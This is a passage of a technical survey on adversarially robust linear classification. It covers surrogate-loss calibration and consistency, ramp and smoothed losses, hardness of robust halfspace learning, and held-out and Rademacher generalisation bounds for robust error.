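Bao and colleagues study linear classifiers with ‖w‖₂ = 1 and no bias under an ℓ2 attack of radius below 1, where every input has length at most 1. They prove that no convex loss of the margin is calibrated for robust error over this class.

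The proof needs only an input x that is longer than ε and has even odds, η = 1/2. By turning w, the classifier can give x any score a between −‖x‖ and ‖x‖. If |a| > ε, the adversary cannot change the prediction, which is right half the time, so the conditional robust error is 1/2. If |a| ≤ ε, the adversary can defeat the classifier whichever label x has, so the conditional robust error is 1. The conditional surrogate risk, meanwhile, is half of

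φ(a) + φ(−a).

This sum is convex in a and has the same value at a and −a, so it is smallest at a = 0, which is in the middle of the zone the adversary can reach. A classifier can therefore minimise the conditional surrogate risk while its conditional robust error is 1/2 above the minimum.

With ε = 0.5, for example, the conditional logistic risk is 0.693 at a score of 0 and 0.737 at a score of 0.6, although only the score of 0.6 is safe. The conditional hinge risk is 1 at both, so minimising it need not lead to the safe score.

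*A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) proves, under the corrected definition, that evaluating the loss at the robust margin does not help. When ‖w‖₂ = 1, the attack subtracts the same ε from every margin m, so φ(m − ε) is still a convex loss of m.

A calibrated loss has to make the vulnerable scores more costly at even odds. For bounded, continuous, non-increasing losses that meet a further condition on their shape, Bao and colleagues prove that calibration is equivalent to

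φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(a) + φ(−a) for every a with ε < a ≤ 1.

The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^(m − β)) satisfies this condition for every shift β > 0. The shifted ramp loss falls linearly from 1 at margin β − 1 to 0 at margin β + 1, and is calibrated when β lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. When β = 0, neither loss is calibrated, because φ(a) + φ(−a) is constant.

### Labels bounded away from even odds

Since the proof relies on inputs with even odds, excluding them can make convex losses calibrated. Massart's noise condition does this by requiring |2η − 1| ≥ ξ at every input, for some fixed ξ > 0. Under this condition, Bao and colleagues prove that the hinge loss is calibrated for any ξ > 0, and that the logistic loss is calibrated if

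ξ > tanh(ε/2).

The hinge loss does better because all scores here lie between −1 and 1, where the loss is linear. If η > 1/2, the conditional hinge risk falls as the score rises, so the best score is the largest available, ‖x‖. The same is true of the robust hinge loss, which the theorem also covers. However, the conditional risk at the edge of the vulnerable zone is only (2η − 1)(‖x‖ − ε) above the minimum. When η is close to 1/2, this difference is tiny, and only a very accurate solver can detect it.

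The conditional logistic risk is lowest at the score ln(η/(1 − η)), or at the nearest available score. That score is above ε exactly when 2η − 1 > tanh(ε/2), which explains the condition. At ε = 0.5, the condition requires every input to have η above 0.622 or below 0.378. The theorem applies the logistic loss to clean margins. For the robust logistic loss, the same calculation gives (1 − e^(−2ε))/(3 + e^(−2ε)) in place of tanh(ε/2), which lowers the threshold on ξ at ε = 0.5 from 0.245 to 0.188.

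Massart's condition is strong. It fails for every ξ if η passes continuously from below 1/2 to above 1/2 across the data, as it does for two overlapping Gaussian classes.

### Experiments with ramp, sigmoid, hinge and logistic losses

Bao and colleagues illustrate the theorem in two dimensions. They drew the classes from Gaussians centred at (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3), with standard deviation 0.142 in each coordinate. They then relabelled as negative every positive point whose coordinates summed to between 0 and 0.25, which put wrong labels close to the natural boundary. The best ramp-loss classifier had 1.2% of points within reach of its boundary under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.1, compared with 10.4% for the best hinge-loss classifier. But the hinge-loss classifier made fewer ordinary errors, so the gap in robust error is probably smaller than the gap between these percentages.

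They also ran gradient descent on this dataset and on a cleaner one, with standard deviation 0.1 and no relabelling. Each had 500 training points and 500 test points. The robust error of the ramp and sigmoid classifiers approached the minimum on both datasets. The hinge classifier came close only on the cleaner one, and the logistic classifier did not come close on either. The logistic result on the cleaner dataset is weak evidence for the theory. The classes in that dataset are equally likely Gaussians with the same spherical covariance, and for such data the logistic minimiser is the best robust classifier. The gap is therefore more likely to come from the sample or the optimiser than from the loss.

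The largest comparison uses MNIST, with the digit 0 against each of the other digits. It reduces the images to two dimensions by principal component analysis, sets the radius to 0.1 and β to 0.5 for all four losses, and runs 1,000 steps of gradient descent in each of 50 trials. The table gives the average robust error.

| Digits | Ramp | Sigmoid | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 8.7% | 32.1% |
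| 0 and 2 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 10.9% | 28.1% |
| 0 and 3 | 10.7% | 12.6% | 12.0% | 30.7% |
| 0 and 4 | 6.9% | 9.3% | 7.2% | 26.9% |
| 0 and 5 | 23.3% | 34.0% | 23.3% | 26.9% |
| 0 and 6 | 12.9% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 28.7% |
| 0 and 7 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 9.0% | 30.2% |
| 0 and 8 | 9.6% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| 0 and 9 | 8.2% | 10.1% | 9.2% | 27.9% |

The hinge loss's robust error is within 0.4 percentage points of the ramp's on five of the nine pairs, and slightly lower on two of those. The logistic loss has a much higher robust error, but its ordinary error is also higher, at 18% to 23% against 1% to 12% for the ramp, so most of the gap comes from mistakes it makes even without an adversary.

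The table provides little evidence about calibration. At radius 0.1, the ramp loss is calibrated only for β between 0.9 and 1.1, so the ramp loss in this experiment, with β = 0.5, is not calibrated. The sigmoid is the only calibrated loss of the four, and it has a higher robust error than the hinge loss on seven of the nine pairs.

### Why calibration is not enough

Calibration treats each input separately, as if a classifier's score there could change without affecting its scores elsewhere. A linear classifier has one weight vector w for all inputs, and the w that suits one input may be bad for another. Calibration implies consistency if the class contains a classifier that nearly minimises the conditional risk at every input, for both the surrogate and the target, but a linear class usually contains no such classifier.

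*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with inputs uniform on the unit circle and an ℓ2 attack of radius √2/2. Inputs in the right half have label +1, those in the lower left quarter have label −1, and those in the upper left quarter have label −1 with probability 3/4. The lowest robust error of any unit-length w is 0.5, reached when w is 0.785 radians (45 degrees) above the horizontal axis. Minimising the hinge, logistic, ramp or sigmoid loss instead gives an angle between 0.12 and 0.15 radians. For the hinge and logistic losses, the resulting robust error is about 0.526.

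The hinge result can be checked by hand. No score exceeds 1, so the hinge risk is a constant minus the average margin, and its minimiser points along the mean of the signed points. That mean is proportional to (3.5, 0.5), at an angle of 0.142 radians. The noisy quarter shifts the mean away from the best robust direction.

This distribution satisfies Massart's condition with ξ = 1/2, and tanh(ε/2) is only 0.34. By the theorem of Bao and colleagues, the hinge and logistic losses are both calibrated for it, yet minimising either one gives the wrong direction. When the length of w can vary, the robust hinge and logistic risks are both lowest at w = 0, which gives no direction at all. This happens because the mean signed point has length 0.56, which is less than the radius.

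Awasthi and colleagues prove that no continuous loss of the margin, convex or not, is consistent for robust error over unit-length linear classifiers. The same is true of any continuous non-increasing loss evaluated at the robust margin. In their proof, they generate labels from a linear classifier w⋆ and flip them at rates that vary across the input space. They choose the rates so that w⋆ still has the lowest robust error but the surrogate's minimiser is far from it. Calibrated nonconvex losses therefore have no general guarantee for linear classifiers either.

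### What robust separability restores

If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, consistency is much easier to obtain, but Awasthi and colleagues show that fixing the length of the weight vector w can still prevent it. In their example, half of the points are positive and lie uniformly on the vertical segment from (0.109, 0) to (0.109, 0.994), and the negative points lie on the mirror-image segment from (−0.109, 0) to (−0.109, −0.994). For an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.1, w = (1, 0) has a margin of 0.109 at every point and so makes no robust errors. But the unit-length w with the lowest hinge risk is almost vertical, at 1.355 radians, because this direction raises the average margin from 0.109 to 0.509. It leaves about 8% of points vulnerable to attack. Minimising the sigmoid loss, which is calibrated, gives almost the same direction.

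Their theorem restores consistency when the lowest robust error in the class is zero, the loss is calibrated, and some classifier in the class reaches the lowest surrogate risk that any classifier can reach. On the two segments, a ramp loss on clean margins meets these conditions if the ramp is only slightly wider than the radius, because w = (1, 0) brings its risk to zero. A convex loss that is zero at some margins below the radius does not meet them, and Awasthi and colleagues give one that has zero risk at an angle of π/6, where about 1% of points are still open to attack.

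Minimising the robust hinge or logistic risk without fixing the length of w avoids both difficulties. On the two segments, w = (112, 0) has a robust margin of 112 × 0.009, just above 1, so its robust hinge risk is zero. The earlier bound for the hinge loss extends to any non-increasing loss φ, with the robust error at most the robust surrogate risk divided by φ(0). If φ tends to zero for large margins, the infimum of the surrogate risk on robustly separable data is zero, so the robust error tends to zero along any sequence of classifiers that minimises the surrogate risk.

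### Classifiers of any shape

The limits of linear classifiers only partly explain the problem. Without an adversary, the hinge and logistic losses are consistent over the class of all measurable functions, which includes essentially any classifier one could write down. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that with an adversary, no convex loss is consistent, even over this class.

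*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed) gives a short counterexample adapted from earlier work. Both classes are equally likely and uniform on the same ball of radius R, and the attack radius is 2R, so the adversary can move any point to any other. A constant prediction has a robust error of 1/2, the lowest possible. The nth classifier in a sequence has score 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. The adversary can always move a point to one where the score has the wrong sign, so the robust error is 1 for every n. The robust surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0), the lowest possible robust surrogate risk when φ is convex.

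Meunier and colleagues warn that how a zero score is treated can change such results, and they recommend assigning zero to one fixed class. Suppose zero instead counts as an error for both labels. When an input has even odds of either label, convex losses are lowest at a score of 0, where the error is then 1 instead of 1/2, so these losses are inconsistent even without an adversary. The counterexample holds under either convention because none of its scores is zero. The even-odds argument for linear classifiers also holds under both, because the adversary can give a small score either sign.

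Frank and Niles-Weed prove that scores near zero are the only obstacle for classifiers of any shape. A continuous, nonnegative, non-increasing loss that tends to zero for large margins is consistent for every distribution exactly when

the lowest value of ½φ(a) + ½φ(−a) over all a is less than φ(0).

For a convex loss, the two sides of the condition are always equal. For the ramp loss of width ρ, the left side is 1/2 and the right side, φ(0), is 1. Whatever the class probabilities at an input, a score that minimises the conditional ramp risk is at least ρ away from zero, so a sequence like the one in the counterexample cannot approach the minimum. The excess robust error (its distance above the minimum) is also at most a constant times the excess robust ramp risk. By the formula that *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* quotes for this result, the constant is 1. These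 results are consistent with the negative theorem for unit-length linear classifiers, because those classifiers cannot adjust their scores separately at each input.

### When convex losses do work, and at what rate

The counterexample needs two identical classes, and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* calls it fairly atypical. The paper shows that, for data with a probability density, the hinge, logistic and other convex losses that are consistent without an adversary remain consistent with one if and only if the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique "up to degeneracy". Two optimal classifiers count as the same if every classifier that agrees with them wherever they agree with each other is also optimal. Equivalently, after some optimal attack, the inputs that are equally likely to belong to either class must have total probability zero.

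An attack can make the two labels equally likely at a point even if they were not equally likely anywhere in the original data. On the four points at ε = 0.5, the adversary can move (−1, 0) and (−2, 1), which have opposite labels, to the same corner. This allows the same failure, even though the dataset has no density. A flexible classifier can give the other two points very high margins and keep its scores close to zero, with both signs, around each of (−1, 0) and (−2, 1). Its robust logistic risk then approaches the minimum, (ln 2)/2, while its robust error is 1/2 instead of the lowest possible 1/4. The same thing happens on any training set in which two points with opposite labels are within 2ε of each other and neither conflicts with any other point.

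If there are no ties, the rate depends on how close the odds come to even after the attack. Let z be a classifier's excess robust surrogate risk over the lowest value any classifier can reach. Applying the paper's theorems to the hinge loss and the natural-logarithm logistic loss gives these bounds on the excess robust error.

| After an optimal attack | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap: the lowest robust error is zero | z | 1.44z |
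| η is always at least 1/4 away from 1/2 | 5.2z | 20z |
| No ties, but η comes arbitrarily close to 1/2, as for Gaussian classes | order of √z | order of the fourth root of z |

The last row omits logarithmic factors. The first row uses the same argument as the bound by φ(0). The second row applies, for instance, when inputs are uniform on two intervals at least 2ε apart, with η = 1/4 on one and η = 3/4 on the other. Its constants come from dividing (3 + √5)/2 by the difference between φ(0) and the lowest conditional risk at η = 1/4. The paper notes that the factor (3 + √5)/2 may not be the best possible. It also leaves open which conditions on the clean data guarantee that the odds stay away from 50–50 after the attack.

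The bound in the last row can be too weak to use. For two one-dimensional Gaussian classes with standard deviation 1, means 1.4 apart and ε = 0.2, a classifier's hinge risk has to be within about 0.002 of the minimum before the bound on its excess robust error falls below 1. The bound weakens further as ε grows and the attack brings the means closer together. At ε = 0.7 the classes coincide and consistency fails.

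A further difficulty with linear classifiers is that z may never reach zero. Robust logistic regression on Gaussian classes with a common covariance is an exception, because its minimum over linear classifiers is also its minimum over all classifiers. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) studies bounds that compare a classifier with the best one in the same hypothesis class. For convex losses at the worst perturbation, these bounds are trivial under mild assumptions that most hypothesis classes satisfy, unless one also makes assumptions about the data.

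### How often the failure matters

Each negative theorem requires only one bad distribution, so the theorems do not show how common the failure is. The measured increase in robust error from using the hinge loss varies widely. It was about 2.6 percentage points on the circle and 8 on the two segments, where fixing the length of w caused the failure. On MNIST, relative to the ramp loss, it was at most 0.4 points on five digit pairs and 5.3 points on the worst pair. These are small problems in two dimensions, and they do not show what happens with thousands of features.

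This failure is most likely when the radius is large compared with the distance between the classes. The clearest warning sign is a mean signed point whose attack norm is close to or below ε, because the surrogate then shrinks w towards zero. Many inputs with nearly even odds are another warning sign, but they are harder to detect because η is unknown. Neither the hinge loss nor the logistic loss is always safer. The hinge loss did much better in the experiments of Bao and colleagues, but on Gaussian classes of unequal size the logistic loss finds the best robust classifier and the hinge loss may not.

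The robust error of any linear classifier has a closed form, so it takes little computation to train several candidates, with different losses or training radii, and compare them at the target radius. On the four points, training with the hinge loss at ε = 1.2 gives w = 0, but training at ε = 0.5 gives w = (2/3, 0). The second classifier has a robust error of 1/2 at radius 1.2, the lowest that any linear classifier through the origin can reach.

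## Nonconvex losses and the cost of minimising robust error directly

When labels are noisy, minimising a convex loss can miss the best robust classifier, because the loss keeps growing as the margin falls. A bounded loss limits the influence of mislabelled points. But it is nonconvex, so a solver usually can't prove that it has found the best classifier, and for some kinds of noise every known method that guarantees a good one is impractically slow.

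### Where a bounded loss has to start falling

The ramp and sigmoid losses never exceed 1. As explained in the previous section, they are calibrated only if φ(a) + φ(−a) is larger at a = ε than at every score a in (ε, 1]. The unshifted versions don't meet this condition.

Shifting the ramp to the right by β puts its upper corner at margin β − 1. The sum of the losses for the two labels is constant when the score is closer to zero than this corner. When the score is further from zero, the sum falls, because the loss for one label stays at its maximum while the loss for the other falls. The sum must start to fall by the time the score reaches ε, so the corner has to lie between −ε and ε, which gives the range from Bao and colleagues, 1 − ε < β < 1 + ε. A ramp loss evaluated at the robust margin has its corner at ε when ‖w‖∗ = 1, and it satisfies the inequality too.

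The sigmoid has no corner and any shift β > 0 works, but the conditional risk can fall only slightly beyond the adversary's reach. With ε = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the sigmoid's conditional risk at even odds falls from 0.616 at the edge of that reach to 0.598 at a score of 1. For the ramp with β = 1, it falls from 0.875 to 0.75. Bao and colleagues also give a loss that needs no shift. It is 1 for negative margins, (1 − m)² for margins m between 0 and 1, and 0 for larger margins. This loss is calibrated for every shift from 0 to ε.

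All these results fix ‖w‖₂ = 1. The constraint matters in practice because doubling w has the same effect as halving the ramp's width.

### A zero gradient without a global minimum

A zero subgradient guarantees that w is optimal if the risk is convex, but not if it is the ramp risk. For the four points, with an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.5 and a ramp of width 1 on the robust margin, the robust margins at w = (−3, 0) are −7.5, −4.5, 1.5 and −7.5. Every point is on a flat part of the ramp, so the gradient is zero and small changes to w don't change the loss. Yet the average loss there is 0.75, compared with 0.25 at w = (2, 0).

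We can still certify (2, 0) on this dataset because the ramp risk is never below the robust error, which is at least 1/4 for every classifier through the origin. On larger datasets, counting arguments like this usually leave a gap between the lower bound and the risk the solver reaches, and we can't tell from the gap whether the bound is loose or the solver has missed the minimum.

Certificates remain useful inside the algorithm. With m now standing for the robust margin, the ramp loss is a difference of two convex functions of w:

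max(0, 1 − m/ρ) − max(0, −m/ρ).

Each round replaces the subtracted function by its tangent at the current w, which gives a convex upper bound on the ramp risk that equals it there. Minimising this bound cannot raise the ramp risk, and a dual bound can certify the minimum. The rounds eventually stop making progress, at a point that depends on the initial w.

### Dohmatob's shrinking bandwidth

Awasthi and colleagues proved that no single continuous loss of the margin is consistent for linear classifiers of fixed length. Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, avoids this obstacle by changing the loss as the sample grows. The method fixes ‖w‖∗ = 1 and minimises the average of

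Q((y(w·x) − ε)/h),

where Q falls smoothly from 1 to 0 and h is called the bandwidth. One choice is Q(t) = 1/(1 + e^t). With h = 1 this is the shifted sigmoid with β = ε, and as h shrinks it approaches the robust 0-1 loss.

The unit-circle example from the previous section shows why the width matters. The table shows where the smoothed loss has its minimum with unlimited data.

| Bandwidth h | Angle of the minimiser | Robust error |
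|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 52.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.530 | 51.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.654 | 50.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.758 | 50.1% |
| Lowest possible | 0.785 | 50.0% |

The sigmoid with h = 1 is calibrated, yet it does no better than the hinge loss, which gave 0.142 radians.

With a finite sample, the excess robust error has two parts. Estimating the robust error of every linear classifier from n points contributes a term of order √(d log n/n). Smoothing contributes the other part, because it changes the loss of points whose margins lie within a few bandwidths of ε. To control this second part, Dohmatob assumes that the probability of a margin falling in an interval tends to zero with the interval's length, at a rate that does not depend on w. This holds if the inputs in each class have a probability density.

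If that probability is at most proportional to the interval's length, as it is for mixtures of Gaussians, the bandwidth should shrink slightly faster than √(d log n/n). The excess robust error is then of order √(d log n/n) with high probability, at every attack radius and for any attack norm. Without stronger assumptions, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor, even when there is no adversary. The method of Dan and colleagues has the faster rate d/n but assumes Gaussian classes. With 20 features and 10,000 points, the two rates are 0.045 and 0.002, ignoring constants and logarithms.

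Narrowing the bandwidth h makes the optimisation harder. The bound on how fast the gradient can change grows like 1/h², so the safe step size shrinks like h². In Dohmatob's experiments h equals √(d log n/n). With 20 features, this falls from 0.96 at 100 points to 0.14 at 10,000, which makes the safe step 50 times smaller. The loss also becomes flat where the margin is far from ε. With the sigmoid at h = 0.14, the slope at a margin 1 away from ε is about 400 times smaller than at ε, so a poor starting point may produce almost no gradient.

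The consistency theorem applies to the global minimiser, but the solver is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where the gradient along the constraint is zero. Dohmatob reports that the stationary points found in experiments with ℓ2 attacks were also global minima. The constraint for these attacks, ‖w‖₂ = 1, is a smooth sphere. For ℓ∞ attacks the constraint is ‖w‖₁ = 1, which is not smooth, and the paper suggests no solver for that case.

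On Gaussian data and on data with every negative coordinate set to zero, the robust error approached the lowest possible value as the sample grew to 10,000. A smaller experiment compared the shrinking bandwidth with h fixed at 1, on two-dimensional Gaussian classes with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 in the two coordinates. Only the shrinking bandwidth reached the lowest robust error. The unequal spread is important because, with equal spread, any strictly decreasing loss finds the best direction given enough data.

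### Separable data and random label noise

The difficulty of finding a good robust classifier depends mainly on the labels. If some linear classifier is robustly correct on every training point, *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) shows how to find one in polynomial time. ("Halfspace" is the usual name for a linear classifier in this literature.) The method is the ellipsoid method, which keeps an ellipsoid that contains valid weight vectors and tests the vector at its centre. If that vector misclassifies an altered input z with label y, every valid w must still satisfy y(w·z) > 0, which rules out at least half of the ellipsoid. The method encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats.

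For norm attacks, the linear and cone programmes described earlier solve the same problem as the ellipsoid method, which is more useful for other attacks, such as rotating an image. It needs only a routine that takes a candidate input and either confirms that the adversary may use it or returns a hyperplane separating it from the allowed inputs. If the allowed set is not convex, its convex hull can replace it, because a linear classifier that is right on every allowed input is also right on their weighted averages. Montasser and colleagues prove that an approximate version of this routine is necessary even to compute the robust loss efficiently.

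They also handle random label noise with a convex surrogate. Suppose that the data were robustly separable before each label was flipped independently with the same probability q < 1/2. With inputs in the unit ball of the attack norm and ‖w‖∗ ≤ 1, they minimise the average of

(1 − λ)(1 − m/ε) for m ≤ ε, and λ(1 − m/ε) for m > ε,

where m is the clean margin and λ is slightly larger than q.

The second slope nearly cancels the effect of flipped labels on safe points, whose margin z under the true label exceeds ε. For these points, the loss rises with z at the rate (1 − λ)/ε if the label is flipped and falls at the rate λ/ε if it is not. Weighting these slopes by q and 1 − q gives an average slope of (q − λ)/ε, which is almost zero, so safe points hardly affect the fit. For z between −ε and ε, the average loss falls steeply as z rises. The ordinary hinge loss has no such cancellation, so flipped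 points far from the boundary shift w towards fitting their wrong labels.

For any t > 0, this method finds in polynomial time a classifier whose robust error on the noisy labels is at most q + t at radius ε/2. The 1/2 can be replaced by any fixed fraction below 1. The result does not contradict the theorems against convex losses, because the proof by Awasthi and colleagues and the circle example both use label noise whose rate varies from place to place. In practice q is unknown, so a practitioner would have to try several values of λ.

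### Arbitrary label noise

If the labels can be wrong in any pattern, there is probably no efficient algorithm for minimising robust error. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019), in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*, recount an earlier proof that even an easier task is NP-hard for ℓ2 attacks. The task is to find, in time polynomial in d, 1/t and 1/ε, a linear classifier whose ordinary error is within t of the lowest robust error.

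The same three researchers therefore relax the goal in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020). They seek a linear classifier whose robust error at, for example, radius 0.9ε is at most 1.1 times the lowest robust error at radius ε, plus t. Inputs lie in the unit ball of the attack norm. Their algorithm builds on an online learner, which updates w after each mistake and makes at most M mistakes if some classifier fits the examples robustly.

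At each step, the algorithm gives the learner a random point that the current w gets wrong. Some of these points have misleading labels. But if the current w is more than 10% worse than the best classifier, at least about 1 in 11 of its mistakes are points that the best classifier gets right. A run succeeds if it picks only such points and does not stop too early. The proof shows that this happens with probability at least (0.1/4)^(M+1), so the algorithm runs many times and keeps the best result. For M = 10, this guarantee requires about 4 × 10¹⁷ runs.

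Since M is of order 1/ε² for an ℓ2 attack, the running time is 2^O(1/ε²) times a polynomial in d and 1/t. For an ℓ∞ attack, M has an extra factor of log d, so the running time is d^O(1/ε²) times a polynomial in 1/t. Ignoring constants, 2^(1/ε²) is about 2,200 at ε = 0.3 and about 10³⁰ at ε = 0.1. The running time grows as the radius shrinks because the best classifier may then have smaller margins, so the algorithm has to search more finely.

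These running times are close to the best possible for algorithms that output a linear classifier. For ℓ2 attacks, the 2019 paper proves that reaching any constant factor takes time exponential in nearly 1/ε², assuming that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. For ℓ∞ attacks, the 2020 paper proves that coming within a factor of 1.5 requires a running time whose exponent of d grows like 1/ε². That proof assumes that even approximating 3SAT takes exponential time, and it covers only small reductions in the radius. A much faster algorithm might exist if its guarantee only had to hold at radius 0.1ε, or if its output did not have to be linear.

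### Known input distributions

*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) allows arbitrary labels and instead assumes that the inputs have a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave) with light tails, uncorrelated coordinates and unit variance. Its algorithm handles ℓ2 attacks and takes d^Õ(1/t²) time and samples, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

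The algorithm fits a polynomial of degree about 1/t² while limiting how often small random perturbations change its value. It then turns the polynomial into predictions of ±1, using up to four different thresholds in different parts of the input space. Finally, it smooths the predictions by changing the prediction at any input where random perturbations change it too often. The resulting classifier's ordinary error is within O(t) of the best linear classifier's, though it is not itself linear. At most an O(ε + t) fraction of inputs lie within ε of an input with a different prediction.

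Adding the two quantities bounds the robust error by the lowest ordinary error plus O(ε + t). The excess over the best robust classifier may therefore be proportional to the radius, so the guarantee is weak against strong attacks. Typical inputs here have length √d, so a modest radius is tiny relative to the data. Rescaling these inputs into a unit ball would make the running times for arbitrary inputs exponential in a power of d.

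Two papers improve on this for Gaussian inputs. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) finds a linear classifier in nearly the same time, whereas the previous best method took d^Õ(1/t⁴). The fraction of standard Gaussian inputs within ε of any hyperplane is at most 0.8ε, so a linear classifier needs no smoothing step. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) replaces linear classifiers with any functions for which the fraction of inputs within ε of a change of label is at most Kε. Its general running time is d^Õ(K²/t⁴).

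The problem is much easier if a constant-factor approximation is enough. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) notes that localisation, which repeatedly refits the classifier using points near its current boundary, achieves an ordinary error within a constant factor of the lowest for classifiers through the origin. The classifier's robust error exceeds its ordinary error by at most O(ε).

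The table compares the main guarantees.

| Labels | Inputs and attack | Robust error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustly separable | Any inputs, convex attack set | Zero on the training points | Polynomial |
| Flipped at one rate q | Unit ball, any ℓp attack | q + t at radius ε/2 | Polynomial |
| Arbitrary | Unit ball, ℓ2 attack | 1.1 × lowest + t at radius 0.9ε | 2^O(1/ε²) × polynomial |
| Arbitrary | Unit ball, ℓ∞ attack | 1.1 × lowest + t at radius 0.9ε | d^O(1/ε²) × polynomial |
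| Arbitrary | Log-concave inputs, ℓ2 attack | Lowest ordinary error + O(ε + t) | d^Õ(1/t²) |

Researchers believe that when labels are arbitrary, coming within t of the lowest error takes at least d^Ω(1/t²) time, even with Gaussian inputs and no adversary. Their evidence is a proof for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages. Dohmatob's estimator provably needs only about d/t² points for Gaussian inputs with arbitrary labels, so a solver that always found the global minimum in polynomial time would beat the conjectured limit. Guaranteeing more than a stationary point therefore probably requires assumptions about the labels.

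### Choosing between the convex and nonconvex fits

In practice, the convex solution is the natural starting point because it has a certificate and usually gives a reasonable direction. If its robust margins are positive on every training point, its robust training error is zero and a ramp loss cannot lower it. Otherwise, the practitioner can rescale w to ‖w‖∗ = 1 and start a ramp-loss fit from it. The ramp should be wide at first, so that distant points have a gradient, and then narrower, to approximate the robust error more closely.

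This works well on the circle with Dohmatob's smoothed loss in place of the ramp. Gradient descent from the hinge direction, with h = 0.05 and small steps, turns w from 0.142 to 0.654 radians and lowers the robust error from 52.6% to 50.5%.

If the convex solution is w = 0, it gives no direction, so a convex fit at a smaller radius can serve as the starting point instead. In the earlier four-point example with a target radius of 1.2, that starting point is w = (2/3, 0). With a ramp of width 1, its ramp risk at the target radius is 0.73. One round of the tangent method can move it to (1.25, 0) and lower the ramp risk to 0.5, the global minimum. The robust error doesn't improve, because it was already as low as possible at the starting point.

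The final choice should be the classifier with the lower robust error at the target radius, measured on data that neither fit has used. If they tie, the convex one is preferable because anyone can check its certificate.

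## From the training sample to new data

Robust error on the training points can be far below robust error on new ones. Yin and colleagues cite a neural network that had 96% accuracy under attack on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on new images. The gap can be just as large for linear classifiers. If the training inputs are linearly independent, a linear classifier can fit any labels, even random ones. At a small enough radius, that classifier has zero robust training error, but it is wrong half the time on new points with random labels.

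### A certificate from held-out data

The simplest guarantee uses n labelled points that played no part in training. Each point is a robust error if y(w·x) ≤ ε‖w‖∗, so counting the errors takes one pass and no search for attacks. The count divided by n is an average of independent outcomes that are each 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can fall below its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

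true robust error ≤ held-out robust error + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 points and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 1.2 percentage points. If the held-out robust error is 5%, the true robust error is therefore at most 6.2% at that confidence level. The allowance doesn't depend on the number of features, the training loss or the solver. Halving it takes four times as many points, and with only four points it would be 61 percentage points.

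Hoeffding's inequality is convenient but loose when errors are rare. The exact binomial upper limit for 500 errors in 10,000 is about 5.4%, and with no errors it is 0.03%.

The same allowance holds for all radii simultaneously. The robust error at radius ε is the share of points whose signed distance from the decision boundary, y(w·x)/‖w‖∗, is at most ε. As a function of ε, this share is the cumulative distribution function of the distances. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the sampling error of the whole curve by the same amount that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single value. A practitioner can therefore plot held-out robust error against the radius, add 1.2 points, and read off a valid upper bound at any radius, even one chosen after seeing the plot.

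The guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, the held-out points must be drawn independently from the same source as the new data. Ten photographs of one object are not independent draws, and last year's spam may differ from next year's.

Second, the classifier must be fixed before anyone looks at the held-out points. Several candidates can be compared on them, but the allowance must then be larger. Dividing δ by 20, for example, gives limits that hold for 20 classifiers simultaneously and raises the allowance from 1.2 to 1.7 points. There is no such simple correction for repeatedly adjusting a classifier in response to its held-out score.

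Third, the adversary must keep to the stated norm and radius and must not change the labels. An ℓ∞ certificate also covers ℓ2 attacks of the same radius, because no coordinate can change by more than the Euclidean length of the perturbation. An ℓ2 certificate need not cover ℓ∞ attacks of the same radius ε, because their Euclidean length can reach ε√d, which is much larger than ε when the dimension d is high.

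### Bounds for every classifier at once

When data are too scarce to set many points aside for testing, we can use the training points to bound the risk. This bound must hold for every classifier that training could have returned, so it must account for how flexible the class of classifiers is.

Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility by testing how well the class can fit noise. Toss a fair coin for each training point to get a random sign σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then find the classifier in the class whose scores match these signs best, in the sense that it makes

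(1/n) Σ σᵢ(w·xᵢ)

as large as possible. The average of this maximum over all the coin tosses is the Rademacher complexity of the class. A class that can match random signs well can also match the accidents of a particular sample. For robust classification, the robust margin yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖∗ replaces the score, and the result is the adversarial Rademacher complexity.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, state the resulting bound. Fix a ramp width ρ in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

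robust error ≤ average robust ramp loss on the training data + (2/ρ) × adversarial complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The proof needs a bounded loss, so minimising the hinge loss doesn't directly give the first term. But the bound holds for any w, including the minimiser of a convex surrogate.

### What the attack adds

Let the class contain all weight vectors with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, and let the attack use the ℓr norm. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the adversarial complexity is at most the ordinary complexity plus

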